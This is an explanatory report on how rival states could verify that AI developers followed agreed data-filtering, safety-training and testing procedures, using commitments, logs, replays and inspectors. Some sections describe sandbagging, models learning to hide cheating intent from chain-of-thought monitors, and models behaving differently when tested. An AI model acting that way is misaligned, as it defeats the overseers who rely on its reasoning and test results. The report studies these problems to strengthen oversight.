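# Attesting that agreed AI safety training and testing procedures were followed

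## What would it mean to prove that a safety procedure was followed?

To make a model less dangerous before release, AI developers remove some kinds of documents from its training data, train it to refuse harmful requests, and test it. States that worry about each other's AI programmes might agree to require these steps of all their developers. The agreed procedure is the data filtering, safety training and testing that the parties have promised to carry out. The prover is the developer or state that claims to have followed the procedure, and the verifier is whoever checks that claim.

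*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines verification as any process that lets the states in an agreement judge whether the others are complying. Some methods need no cooperation from the state being checked. For example, a satellite can photograph a data centre under construction, but the photograph cannot show what data the computers inside are processing. Harack and colleagues conclude that one-sided methods have limited use for rules about computation. The party being checked therefore has to take part. It will also want to avoid revealing its data, its methods or the model itself to a rival, so proposals for verification rely on cryptography, special hardware and inspectors with restricted access.

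### How developers build a large model

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and anyone with a copy of them and the accompanying code can run the model.

Developers start by collecting text, code and images, much of it from the web, and filtering this data. Some filters remove spam and duplicates. A safety filter removes documents that the developer does not want the model to learn from, such as laboratory instructions for growing dangerous viruses. It may be a list of forbidden terms, or a smaller model that gives every document a score between 0 and 1, in which case the developer removes documents that score above a cut-off.

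Main training, or pretraining, comes next. The weights start as random numbers. The computer feeds the model a batch of passages, has it predict each next fragment of text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. In its simplest form one step is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η · g(t)

Here w(t) is the list of all weights after t steps. The gradient, g(t), lists how much the error would change if each weight rose a little, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Each step starts from the weights the previous step produced. A large run repeats the calculation many thousands of times, on thousands of chips, over weeks or months.

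Safety training uses much the same arithmetic on different data. People or other models write suitable answers to harmful requests, or rank the model's answers, and further updates move the weights towards the preferred behaviour. The result is still a single list of numbers, none of which is labelled with the document or stage of training that produced it.

The developer then tests the model by giving it a set of questions and tasks and scoring the answers. If the scores are acceptable, the developer releases the model, either by running it on its own servers for customers or by publishing the weights. Many developers keep training after that and release updated versions under a similar name, so an agreement about "the model" has to refer to one particular set of weights.

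### Seeds, commitments and signatures

Training involves many random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Computers usually generate these choices with a formula that starts from a single number, called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. A verifier who has the data, the code and the seed can therefore try to repeat parts of a run and compare the results.

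A commitment is a short cryptographic fingerprint that binds its maker to a file without revealing the file. The usual tool is a hash function, H, which turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common one, always gives 256 bits, or 64 characters when written in hexadecimal. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same one. To commit to a file m, the developer picks a long random string r and publishes

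c = H(r, m)

Suppose that in March a developer publishes c, the hash of a file m combined with a random string r. The random string stops outsiders from testing guesses about the file against c. In June, the developer lets an inspector see r and m. The inspector computes the hash, and if it matches c, the file is the one the developer had in March. The match gives no evidence that the developer trained anything on that file.

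A digital signature ties a message to whoever holds a secret key. The holder signs with this key, and anyone else can use a matching public key to check that the signature is genuine and that nobody has altered the message since. An attestation is a signed statement that a particular computation or event took place. Its value depends on who or what controls the key. If the developer signs "we filtered the data", the verifier learns only that the developer claims to have done so. The same statement is stronger evidence if the signature comes from an inspector who watched the filtering, or from a chip that the developer cannot tamper with.

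### Checking the process and checking the model

All of this concerns process verification, which means checking that the developer carried out the agreed steps. Outcome verification means checking the properties of the finished model. It would be the better choice if it worked well, because states want models that are aligned. Roughly, an aligned model reliably pursues the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is watching. If a verifier could dependably measure alignment, it could ignore which filter the developer had used.

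There is no accepted test for alignment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists whose views are not necessarily the UN's, says that many properties of advanced models are hard to verify directly, even for the companies that built them. It adds that current techniques for studying a model's inner workings are too weak to let one party reliably verify those workings for another. Ordinary tests cover only the situations the testers thought of. They are also vulnerable to sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could. Harack and colleagues list this among the open-ended challenges of model evaluation.

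Process verification avoids that difficulty because running a filter is an event that happens on certain machines on certain days and leaves records. Two hostile governments could in principle agree on whether it happened even if they disagreed completely about what alignment is. But confirming that the steps were followed may be of little use, because it indicates safety only to the extent that the steps produce safety. No developer yet has a validated procedure, meaning one that evidence shows to produce the intended safety property.

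### An agreement with three clauses

An invented example helps to keep the problem concrete. Two rival states sign an agreement that covers every advanced model their developers release. It has three clauses:

1. The data clause: all pretraining data must pass an agreed filter.
2. The safety-training clause: the model must receive an agreed course of safety training.
3. The testing clause: the developer must run an agreed test suite on the final weights before release.

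The testing clause is a rule about process, even though tests measure outcomes. A developer complies by running the suite and reporting the scores honestly, however bad they are. If the two states also required a minimum score, checking compliance would verify the outcomes the suite measures, but still not alignment.

A developer in one state can prove to the other state that this agreement has made its model safer only if five conditions hold. Any one of them can fail even when the other four hold.

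| Link | A way for it to break in the example |
|---|---|
| The text says what counts as compliance | The data clause bans "hazardous biology" without defining it, so the developer picks a filter that removes almost nothing |
| The developer ran the declared steps as declared | The developer filters the data, commits to the clean version, and trains on the original |
| Nothing undeclared changed the model | After the safety training, and before the tests, an unrecorded round of training makes the model willing to help with cyberattacks |
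| The tested weights are the released weights | The developer tests the finished model and releases a copy saved before safety training began |
| The steps make the model safer | The developer does everything correctly, and the model works out the missing biology from the harmless papers that passed the filter |

These questions call for different kinds of evidence. The clarity of the procedure's text depends on how it is drafted. Only experiments can show whether the steps make models safer, and signatures and inspectors can't help with that. The remaining questions are about what certain computers did, and cryptography, hardware and people on site can all help answer them. Undeclared training, meaning any change to the weights that the prover leaves out of its record, is especially hard to rule out because the prover has to show that something did not happen. A signed log of a thousand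 training steps is decent evidence that those steps took place, but it is no evidence that another step wasn't run on a different machine.

Some made-up numbers show how the links combine. Suppose the verifier is 90 per cent confident in each of the first four links, given that the ones before it hold, and 50 per cent confident in the last, that the steps work. Its confidence in the whole chain is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 33 per cent. Flawless drafting and technical proof would raise that only to 50 per cent. Keeping the same verification but finding steps that work nine times in ten would raise it to about 59 per cent. The real probabilities are unknown, but because they multiply, research on verification and research on the procedures make each other more valuable, and an agreement needs both to do well.

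### What the United States and China have agreed

No agreement like the invented one exists as of December 2026. The closest the two leading AI powers have come was at their Washington summit in September, where President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold talks, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing calls an AI dialogue, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House planned a meeting by November.

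In a speech on 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help with the first link, because states that have compared their tests will find it easier to write a clause that both read in the same way. It would not help with the other links. The War on the Rocks analysis of the September deal (2026) notes that neither the dialogue nor the incident channel has any mechanism for verification or enforcement. It classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, non-binding steps that rivals take to become less opaque to each other.

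Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Before the talks, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI (Daily Sabah, *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety risks, according to the Chinese account carried by The Straits Times (*China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan*, 2026).

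A day later Trump changed his tone and told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what these would be or when anyone would negotiate them. The same day, Bessent announced a separate understanding that humans must take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this understanding, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

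More may come at the G20 summit near Miami on 14 and 15 December (Infobae, *Agenda de Sheinbaum en Miami*, 2026), where the two presidents should meet for the fourth time this year. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

### How much a verifier could check today

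The UN Scientific Advisory Board is fairly optimistic that the technology would be ready if the politics changed. The things it says can be verified "today or in the near future" include where training data came from and whether a developer complied with protocols for safety evaluation and mitigation. The Board names four ways to do this: audits by people, software records that are hard to falsify, hardware that attests to what it ran, and legal protection for whistleblowers.

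That claim would cover a good part of the invented agreement, but the Board does not say which items on its list belong to "today" and which to "the near future". The data clause also requires that every document passed the filter and that the model learned from nothing else, which is more than knowing where the data came from. Above all, it matters who is checking. A government auditing one of its own companies can rely on law and some trust. Between rival states, the Board says, verification through computing hardware would require tamper-resistant equipment, joint inspection of hardware and software for hidden back doors, and secure supply chains. The expert estimates it cites for hardware that could satisfy rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

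Harack and colleagues are more cautious. They assume difficult conditions, such as training spread over many small data centres and AI systems that do secret military work. They judge that, under these conditions, states could not verify an agreement to regulate computations in data centres if they implemented it today, but could after five years of serious effort. Their assessment is the better guide for two distrustful states, because all three clauses of the example are rules about computations in data centres.

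Some clauses are closer to being provable than others, however. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to compare methods for producing trustworthy evidence about AI systems. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the account by the research organisation FAR.AI, which co-hosted the event, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable with current methods. It lists assurance about how a developer trained the model as a direction for future research. Proving that the released weights are the ones that were tested is therefore closer to feasible than proving anything in the data clause or the safety-training clause. For those two clauses, a verifier in December 2026 would have to rely largely on the records that a developer chose to show and on people such as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with access close to an employee's.

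## Can a safety procedure be written precisely enough for a foreign inspector to check?

Drafters could specify a data filter or a test suite precisely enough for a foreign inspector to check. Safety training is harder to specify because it depends on a written description of good behaviour, which two governments may read differently. The texts that governments and developers use today are much less precise than an inspector would need. Most require a developer to use good methods and explain its choices. That can work between a company and its own regulator, but it gives a rival state very little to check the developer's records against.

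### Three ways to write a rule

A prescriptive rule lists the steps the developer must follow. A risk-management rule requires the developer to identify dangers, choose its own measures against them and document its reasoning. A results rule specifies a property the finished model must have and lets the developer choose the method.

Suppose the two states in the hypothetical agreement want to keep dangerous virology out of their models. A prescriptive rule could require the developer to delete every training document that a named classifier scores at 0.7 or above. An inspector would then check the developer's records against the rule. Even two inspectors who are hostile to each other should reach the same answer, though they won't learn from the check whether 0.7 was a sensible cut-off.

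Under a risk-management rule, the developer writes a plan for dealing with virology. The inspector can check that the plan exists, that the right people signed it before training began, and that the developer then followed it. Whether the plan was good enough is a matter of opinion. Many such plans take the form of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Somebody has to decide what counts as acceptably safe, and a rival state may not decide in good faith.

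OpenAI has moved towards rules of this kind. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that another member of staff must write a dissenting report on each safety case, several senior leaders each hold a veto, and training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. An inspector could confirm that a dissenting report exists and that a run paused when it should have, but would find it much harder to show that the dissent was serious.

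OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases, with a safety review before a model advances to its next stage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* notes that the company expects its approach to keep changing. That is reasonable for a company's own policy, but a state that accepted such a policy as proof of compliance would be relying on a text that the other side's developer can rewrite.

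A results rule might require that the finished model answer no more than 10 per cent of an agreed set of virology questions. This is outcome verification, so the inspector needs access to the model and can ignore its history.

### The data clause

A loose draft of the first clause would read: "Developers shall take appropriate measures to remove hazardous biological information from pretraining data." Almost any filter would satisfy it. A checkable draft has to be much longer. The figures in it and in the two drafts that follow it are invented.

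> The developer shall divide all pretraining text into passages of at most 1,000 words and remove duplicates. It shall then score every passage with the classifier in Annex A, version 3.2, and delete every passage that scores 0.70 or more. After scoring, it shall not alter the remaining text or add to it. On the annex's reference set, the classifier as installed shall miss no more than 2 per cent of hazardous passages and delete no more than 1 per cent of harmless ones. The developer shall keep every score and shall publish a commitment to the filtered data before training starts.

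The annex would give the hash of the classifier's file so that nobody could substitute a weaker version. It would limit passage length because a textbook with three dangerous pages among 600 may get a low score as a whole. It would also specify the order of operations, since a developer could otherwise filter its data and then add translations or text written by another model.

In a collection of a billion passages, of which 100,000 are hazardous, the draft would allow the developer to miss 2,000 hazardous passages and discard about 10 million harmless ones. For a given classifier, a lower cut-off removes more hazardous passages but also more harmless ones. The parties would have to negotiate both permitted error rates.

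To check the result, an inspector could draw passages at random from the filtered data and score them again. If a fraction p of the passages should have gone, the chance that n draws miss all of them is

(1 − p)^n

If one passage in 1,000 is wrong, an inspector who checks 3,000 random passages has about a 5 per cent chance of missing every error. Keeping the same chance when one in a million is wrong takes about 3 million passages. Software does the scoring, so even the larger number may be practical if the developer lets the inspector's program read the data. The written procedure also needs to allow a small tolerance, because chips round numbers differently and a passage that scores 0.6999 on one machine may score 0.7001 on another. To check whether the developer then trained on the filtered data, the inspector needs the record of the training run.

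### The safety-training clause

The loose version is: "Developers shall train models to refuse harmful requests, in line with best practice." A checkable version fixes the data, the reward, the amount of training and the standard of behaviour:

> The developer shall start from the weights at the end of pretraining, to which it has published a commitment, and train the model for 4,000 steps on the 200,000 requests in Annex B, with 512 answers per step. The grader in Annex B, version 2.1, shall score each answer against the behavioural specification, version 5. The reward shall be R = h − 5v. The developer shall log every answer, score and reward, and shall not change the weights afterwards.

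Here h is a score from 0 to 1 for helpfulness, and v is 1 if the answer breaks a rule in the specification and 0 if it does not. A fully helpful answer to a request for malware gets 1 − 5 = −4, while a flat refusal gets 0, so training favours refusing. For a harmless request, helping gets up to 1 and refusing gets 0, so training favours helping. An inspector can recompute R from the log, rerun the grader on a sample of answers and count the steps.

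The behavioural specification, a written account of how the model should respond, is the least precise part of the procedure. "Do not assist attacks on infrastructure" clearly rules out explaining how to disable a power station, but it is less clear whether it rules out telling a student how a famous computer worm spread. Governments also disagree about which political speech is harmful. Drafters could reduce the problem by attaching several hundred worked cases, each with acceptable and unacceptable answers, and by agreeing to use the fixed grader's verdict for everything else. The parties would then argue once, when they choose the grader, instead of after every training run, but the grader's mistakes would become part of the agreed procedure.

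Specifying the number of training steps is also difficult, because four thousand steps may change a small model a great deal and a larger one much less. The annex could vary the number by model size, or require training to continue until the model refuses 98 per cent of a hidden set of harmful requests. The second option would add a required result to the prescribed procedure.

### The testing clause

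A loose testing clause says: "Developers shall test models thoroughly for dangerous capabilities, using state-of-the-art methods." The checkable one is:

> The developer shall run the 400 tasks in Annex C on the weights it will release, using the serving software in the annex, with external safety filters off. The model shall have a code interpreter, no internet access, at most 200,000 tokens per attempt and ten attempts per task. The developer shall choose its prompts on 100 separate practice tasks and shall spend at least 80 staff hours doing so. A task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. The developer shall not release a model that solves more than 60 tasks.

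Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The limit on attempts can decide the outcome. If a model solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 10 per cent, the model has a 10 per cent chance of success with one attempt and a 65 per cent chance with ten.

Under this draft, a low score permits release, so the developer has an incentive to test weakly. Requiring 80 hours of work on prompts is a poor safeguard, because staff can spend that time writing weak ones. It would be better for the verifier's own experts to write the prompts.

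The pass mark also needs care. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 74 to 89 per cent, so a mark of 80 would not reliably separate that model from a slightly weaker one. The draft above uses a plain count of solved tasks, which an inspector can check easily, but a dangerous model could pass by luck. Proving that the developer ran these tests on the weights it released requires other tools.

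### How far existing texts go

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has a Safety and Security chapter for developers of the most advanced models. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects those developers to test and secure their models. Developers can voluntarily sign the code as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding information and recalling models, began on 2 August 2026, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

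The chapter mostly sets out a rule for managing risk. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories accept that appropriate measures will often need to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The drafters considered firmer targets but dropped them. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained no key performance indicators, and according to its introduction, readers should not expect any in the final text.

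The Code is more detailed on testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the Code's Appendix 3.2 with the practice of eight developers. The appendix requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which means bringing out what a model can do. The methods should match the abilities of people who might misuse the model, and examples include extra computing time, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. The Code does not specify how much of each is enough.

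Signatories must also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not explain what this means in practice, and proposes three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send questions and read answers. The middle level adds limited views of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. The highest gives full access, including the ability to retrain the model. The time evaluators get also varies. Two outside evaluators, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

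*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, covers automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers. It says evaluators should keep full logs and record the model version, the exact version of the test code and every relevant setting. A foreign inspector would need the same information to repeat a test. The document also suggests, as a rule of thumb, using a handful of tasks for exploration, 70 to 80 per cent for adjusting prompts and 20 to 30 per cent for the final score.

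Most of the remaining advice is to make a choice, justify it and write it down. The table shows what a treaty drafter would have to add to this document and to the Code.

| Existing requirement | What it leaves to judgement | A checkable replacement (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: state-of-the-art elicitation | Which methods count, and how much effort | Named tools, 200,000 tokens, ten attempts |
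| EU Code: appropriate access for outside evaluators | How deep the access goes and how long it lasts | Next-word probabilities, for 20 working days |
| Network: several trials per test item | How many | Ten |
| Network: check automated graders against human judgement | The size of the sample and the tolerable disagreement | 500 answers, at least 95 per cent agreement |
| Network: record whether safeguards were on, and why | Which setting to use | Off |

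An inspector who repeats a test with identical settings may still get a different score. The Network warns that answers vary even when evaluators set deliberate randomness to zero, and that the same model may have materially different capabilities when served by different providers. A treaty would therefore have to specify the serving software and accept a range of scores when an inspector repeats a test.

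The document's scope is a bigger limitation. It leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards, including automated tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, as well as tests of AI agents and of how a model is inclined to behave. These tests bear most directly on whether safety training worked. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it offers no help with setting a pass mark.

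The same group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, listed its areas of agreement in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agree, for instance, that evaluators should state their objectives in advance, make tests repeatable in principle and report uncertainty. They have not settled what evaluators should prioritise, how much they should disclose, how flexible a report template should be, or how to test a whole AI system rather than a model alone. The ten members are the United States, the EU and eight other countries. China is not one of them, so an American-Chinese agreement could not simply adopt the network's consensus as common ground.

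### Checking a prohibition

An agreed procedure may also forbid certain practices. Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating or other bad intentions. In September 2026, OpenAI recommended that this reasoning not be shown to automated graders during reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

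The reason is an earlier OpenAI finding, quoted by the blogger Zvi in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, that training a model's reasoning to avoid thoughts of cheating does not remove all the misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intent. For example, if a grader penalises a model for writing "I'll fake the test result", the model may learn to fake the result without writing that.

Developers have accidentally broken the rule against grading a model's chain of thought during training. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports several such incidents. The company found no clear loss in how well it could monitor the models, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.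 Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function and went unnoticed across several models. A developer that signed a statement of compliance before discovering such an error would have done so sincerely, but the statement would have been false.

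For every attempt in training, a better record would contain the full transcript with the chain of thought marked, the exact text that each grader received, and the reward. The developer would also commit to the program that prepares the graders' input. An inspector could then search that input for the marked reasoning and recompute the reward from the input alone. A large discrepancy between the recomputed and recorded rewards would suggest that something else had influenced the reward.

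Searching a sample will probably catch a fault as common as Anthropic's. If 8 per cent of chains of thought are exposed, a random sample of 50 has only about a 1.5 per cent chance of missing them all. But Redwood Research also describes an earlier error that affected far fewer attempts, mostly near the end of training, so the inspector should sample each stage and each type of task separately.

OpenAI also recommends write-once storage for transcripts, according to The Indian Express. This prevents later editing, but inspectors still could not use the transcripts to find a grader that the developer never logged. The agreement would also have to specify the consequences of an accident. Under a zero-tolerance rule, both companies would have been in breach over incidents of uncertain harm. Requiring developers to report any exposure within days, and to retrain if it exceeds a set percentage,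 would give them less reason to hide mistakes.

### Secrets and hazardous lists

Developers often want to hide the details that make a clause checkable. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who see next-word probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, and that evaluators who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another. They suggest safeguards such as secure reading rooms, escorts, accounts that expire, records of every file opened and non-disclosure agreements. These should help with commercial auditors, but a non-disclosure agreement is a weaker restraint on an inspector who reports to a rival government, because no court could easily punish a leak.

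The developer could keep the detailed procedure confidential and include only a commitment to it in the public agreement. An inspector would read the procedure in a secure room and compare it with the records. The developer could still commit to a useless procedure, so experts from both sides would have to approve the text before it took effect.

Some of the material is itself dangerous. A complete list of the terms a biology filter looks for could guide someone who wants to make a weapon, and a good test of weapons knowledge contains the answers. ISED Canada recommends that evaluators withhold such data from the public and instead describe how they built and validated it, perhaps with synthetic examples. Vetted recipients who need the details could receive more. Two rival states would have to decide whether to treat each other as vetted recipients or have a few jointly approved specialists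 hold the lists.

A second reason tests have to stay secret is that a developer could train on the tasks. Commitments can fix the order of events so that neither side can adjust its work in response to the other's. The test writers first publish a commitment to the tasks, and the developer then publishes a commitment to its finished weights. Only then are the tasks revealed to the people running the test. The test writers need new tasks for the next model, since the developer may now know the old ones.

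### Recipes that age

A filter or test that was adequate in January may be obsolete by summer. A requirement to use "state of the art" methods doesn't go out of date, because it names no particular method, but that also makes it hard to check. Drafters could put the lasting obligations in the main text and the versions, cut-offs and task lists in annexes that a technical body revises every few months.

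Candidates for such a body are only beginning to appear. Zvi reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards organisation by early 2027. OpenAI has also called for international standards that define good evidence and set baselines for safeguards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. China would have little reason to accept annexes written by three American companies, so the body would need members from both states. If each state had a veto, either could block an update its own developers disliked, so the old annex should stay in force until the parties replace it.

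An annex may be revised before a training run ends. A sensible rule would apply the filter version in force when pretraining begins, because nobody can refilter data a model has already learned from. For tests, the version in force at release makes more sense.

An equivalence rule would also add flexibility by letting a developer use its own filter if it caught at least as many hazardous passages as the agreed one on a hidden reference set. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a related rule in the EU Code. Developers can skip independent external evaluation if they show that a model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, judged partly by comparable benchmark performance.

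A judgment that two procedures are equivalent is only as reliable as the measure used to compare them. There is a reasonable measure for filters, because experts can label passages as hazardous or harmless. No accepted test can compare the alignment of two models, so safety training lacks such a measure. An agreement could therefore let developers substitute filters fairly freely but require the agreed safety training until the technical body approved an alternative.

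### Following the letter

Precise rules also make it easier to comply without improving safety. A developer could tune its substitute filter to the style of the reference set, or pass every agreed test with a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. ISED Canada warns that overly rigid approaches to evaluation reporting may encourage gaming, and a rigid treaty clause carries the same risk.

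The chain-of-thought rule shows that this can happen without bad faith. In OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), better pretraining and some architecture changes improved models' ability to reason without writing anything down. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase their control over what they wrote. OpenAI calls its measurements imperfect, but they suggest that a developer could hide the chain of thought from every grader and still end up with a model whose written reasoning reveals less.

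A strict ban could also prevent useful work. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and monitoring improved in all three. The method uses no outside monitor, but its reward still depends on the chain of thought, so a ban on any such reward would prohibit it. A ban on graders reading the chain of thought might also prohibit it, depending on whether the reward formula counts as a grader.

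The parties could add a general duty not to defeat the purpose of the agreement. An inspector could not check compliance with that duty from a log, and each state would be tempted to accuse the other of breaking it. States would do better to cite the duty when asking the technical body to close a loophole in the next annex than to use it to declare a violation. Inspectors would then enforce only the written steps, so a developer that found a loophole could use it until the annex changed.

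## Can a record of a training run be checked without repeating the whole run?

A verifier can check the record without repeating the whole run, but will probably catch only extensive cheating. The developer records every step of the training run, and the verifier recomputes a small random share of them. The verifier will probably catch at least one falsified step if there are hundreds, but will probably miss them all if there are only five. Someone trustworthy has to do the recomputing. Researchers have tried the method only on models much smaller than the ones an agreement would cover.

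### What the record contains

Besides the weights, most developers' training programs keep running averages of past gradients, called the optimizer state. A training step then has three inputs and two outputs:

(w(i+1), s(i+1)) = f(w(i), s(i), d(i))

Here w(i) is the weights before step i, s(i) is the optimizer state, d(i) is the batch of data along with any seed the step uses, and f is the training program. A verifier who has f and these inputs can replay the step, which means running it again and comparing the result with the recorded one. The verifier can therefore check step 70,000 without running the 69,999 steps before it.

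A training transcript is a record of the data, code, seeds and intermediate states that is complete enough for others to do this. Keeping every intermediate state would be very expensive. A trillion weights take about 2 terabytes at two bytes each, so saving them after each of 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. Developers therefore save the full weights only occasionally, in files called checkpoints, and can record commitments for the steps in between.

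Each entry in the transcript can include a hash of everything before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry(i))

If the developer later alters entry 500, h(500) and every hash after it change. A verifier who already holds the last hash can therefore detect any change to the record.

A Merkle tree does a similar job for a data set. The developer hashes every passage, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains, which it publishes. It can later prove that a passage belongs to the set by showing about 30 hashes, even if the set contains a billion passages.

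These tools prevent later changes to a record, but the developer may have written false entries in the first place. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (Xu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a ledger for data markets, where sellers want to show that their data improved a model. Each entry contains the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, some test results and a commitment to the new weights. An auditor recomputes the hashes and checks that the first and last weights are the expected ones. Xu and colleagues note that this establishes the integrity of the record but does not prove that the steps were computed correctly. A developer could train on unfiltered data, enter the identifiers of filtered documents beside the resulting weights, and pass the audit. A replay would reveal the false entries, because training on the filtered documents would not produce those weights.

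### Proof-of-Learning and Proof-of-Training-Data

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed replay as a way to settle who owns a model. During training, a company keeps the list of data batches and saves the weights at intervals. If the model leaks and the company needs to prove that it did the training, a verifier picks some pairs of saved weights, reruns the training between them, and checks that the first leads to the second. A thief would have only the final weights, and Jia and colleagues argued that working backwards from them to invent a training history would take at least as much computation as training the model.

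Later work found vulnerabilities in this early scheme that let a forger get a false proof accepted. Jia and colleagues also designed it to stop people who were trying to avoid the cost of training, which is too modest a goal for rival states. A state that has trained a model on forbidden data has already paid for one run, and may be willing to pay for another if that produces a convincing alibi.

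Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, took on this harder problem, which they call Proof-of-Training-Data. The developer should be unable to find a second data set that would also explain its final weights, even if it spends more on the forgery than on the original training. Their main defence is to derive the seed from the data:

seed = H(H(d1), H(d2), …, H(dn), r)

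Here d1 to dn are the documents, and r is a short random number that lets the developer run several experiments on the same data. Editing even one document changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and reshuffles all the documents. This hinders a forger who wants to start from weights already close to the final ones, or to write documents that push the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen step.

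Choi and colleagues also found a cheap way to test whether the developer used the data it declared. Just after training on a passage, a language model predicts it unusually well, and the advantage then fades. They measure this with a memorisation score for a passage d at weights w:

M(d, w) = average error on passages kept out of training − error on d

In an honest transcript, the average score for each segment of data peaks at the checkpoint saved just after the model trained on it. If the developer invented the checkpoints, the peaks are missing or in the wrong places. The test worked on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and the effect was clearer in larger models of up to a billion weights. Scoring 1 per cent of the data and checking the seed takes about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training, not counting any replays.

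The memorisation test can't reveal secretly added data, because the verifier doesn't know which passages to look for, but replaying part of the run can reveal it. When Choi and colleagues added 5 per cent computer code to one segment of a run on web text, replaying that segment gave measurably different weights. The verifier still has to choose the right segment, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their defences would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few places.

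Two other limits matter for an agreement between states. The verifier sees the developer's data, code and weights, which a rival government would want. Zero-knowledge proofs aim to avoid this disclosure. The data must also exist before training starts, because the seed can't be computed without it. That rules out reinforcement learning, which trains the model on answers it generates during the run.

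### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, move the replays onto the developer's own machines and carry them out while the model trains. They built the system to help researchers trust each other's published results, but a treaty verifier has much the same problem. An attesting program runs beside the training program and does the following for every update:

1. It records a sketch of the current weights, which is a compact fingerprint, together with a hash of the optimizer state and a hash of the data batch.
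2. The developer's program performs the update, and the attesting program records the sketch of the new weights and the hash of the new optimizer state.
3. The attesting program computes a random number between 0 and 1 from these entries and the earlier record. If the replay rate is 1 per cent, it replays the update when the number is 0.01 or less.
4. In a replay, it runs the declared training function on the original inputs. It compares the new sketch and the full optimizer state with the recorded versions, and also compares one weight chosen at random.
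5. It signs the entries with a key that it uses only once and links them to the previous record.

The developer has to commit to the result of each update before anyone knows whether it will be replayed, so it can't cheat only on the updates that won't be. When training ends, the verifier checks the signatures, the links and the starting weights. It then computes the sketch of the finished model and looks for it in the record.

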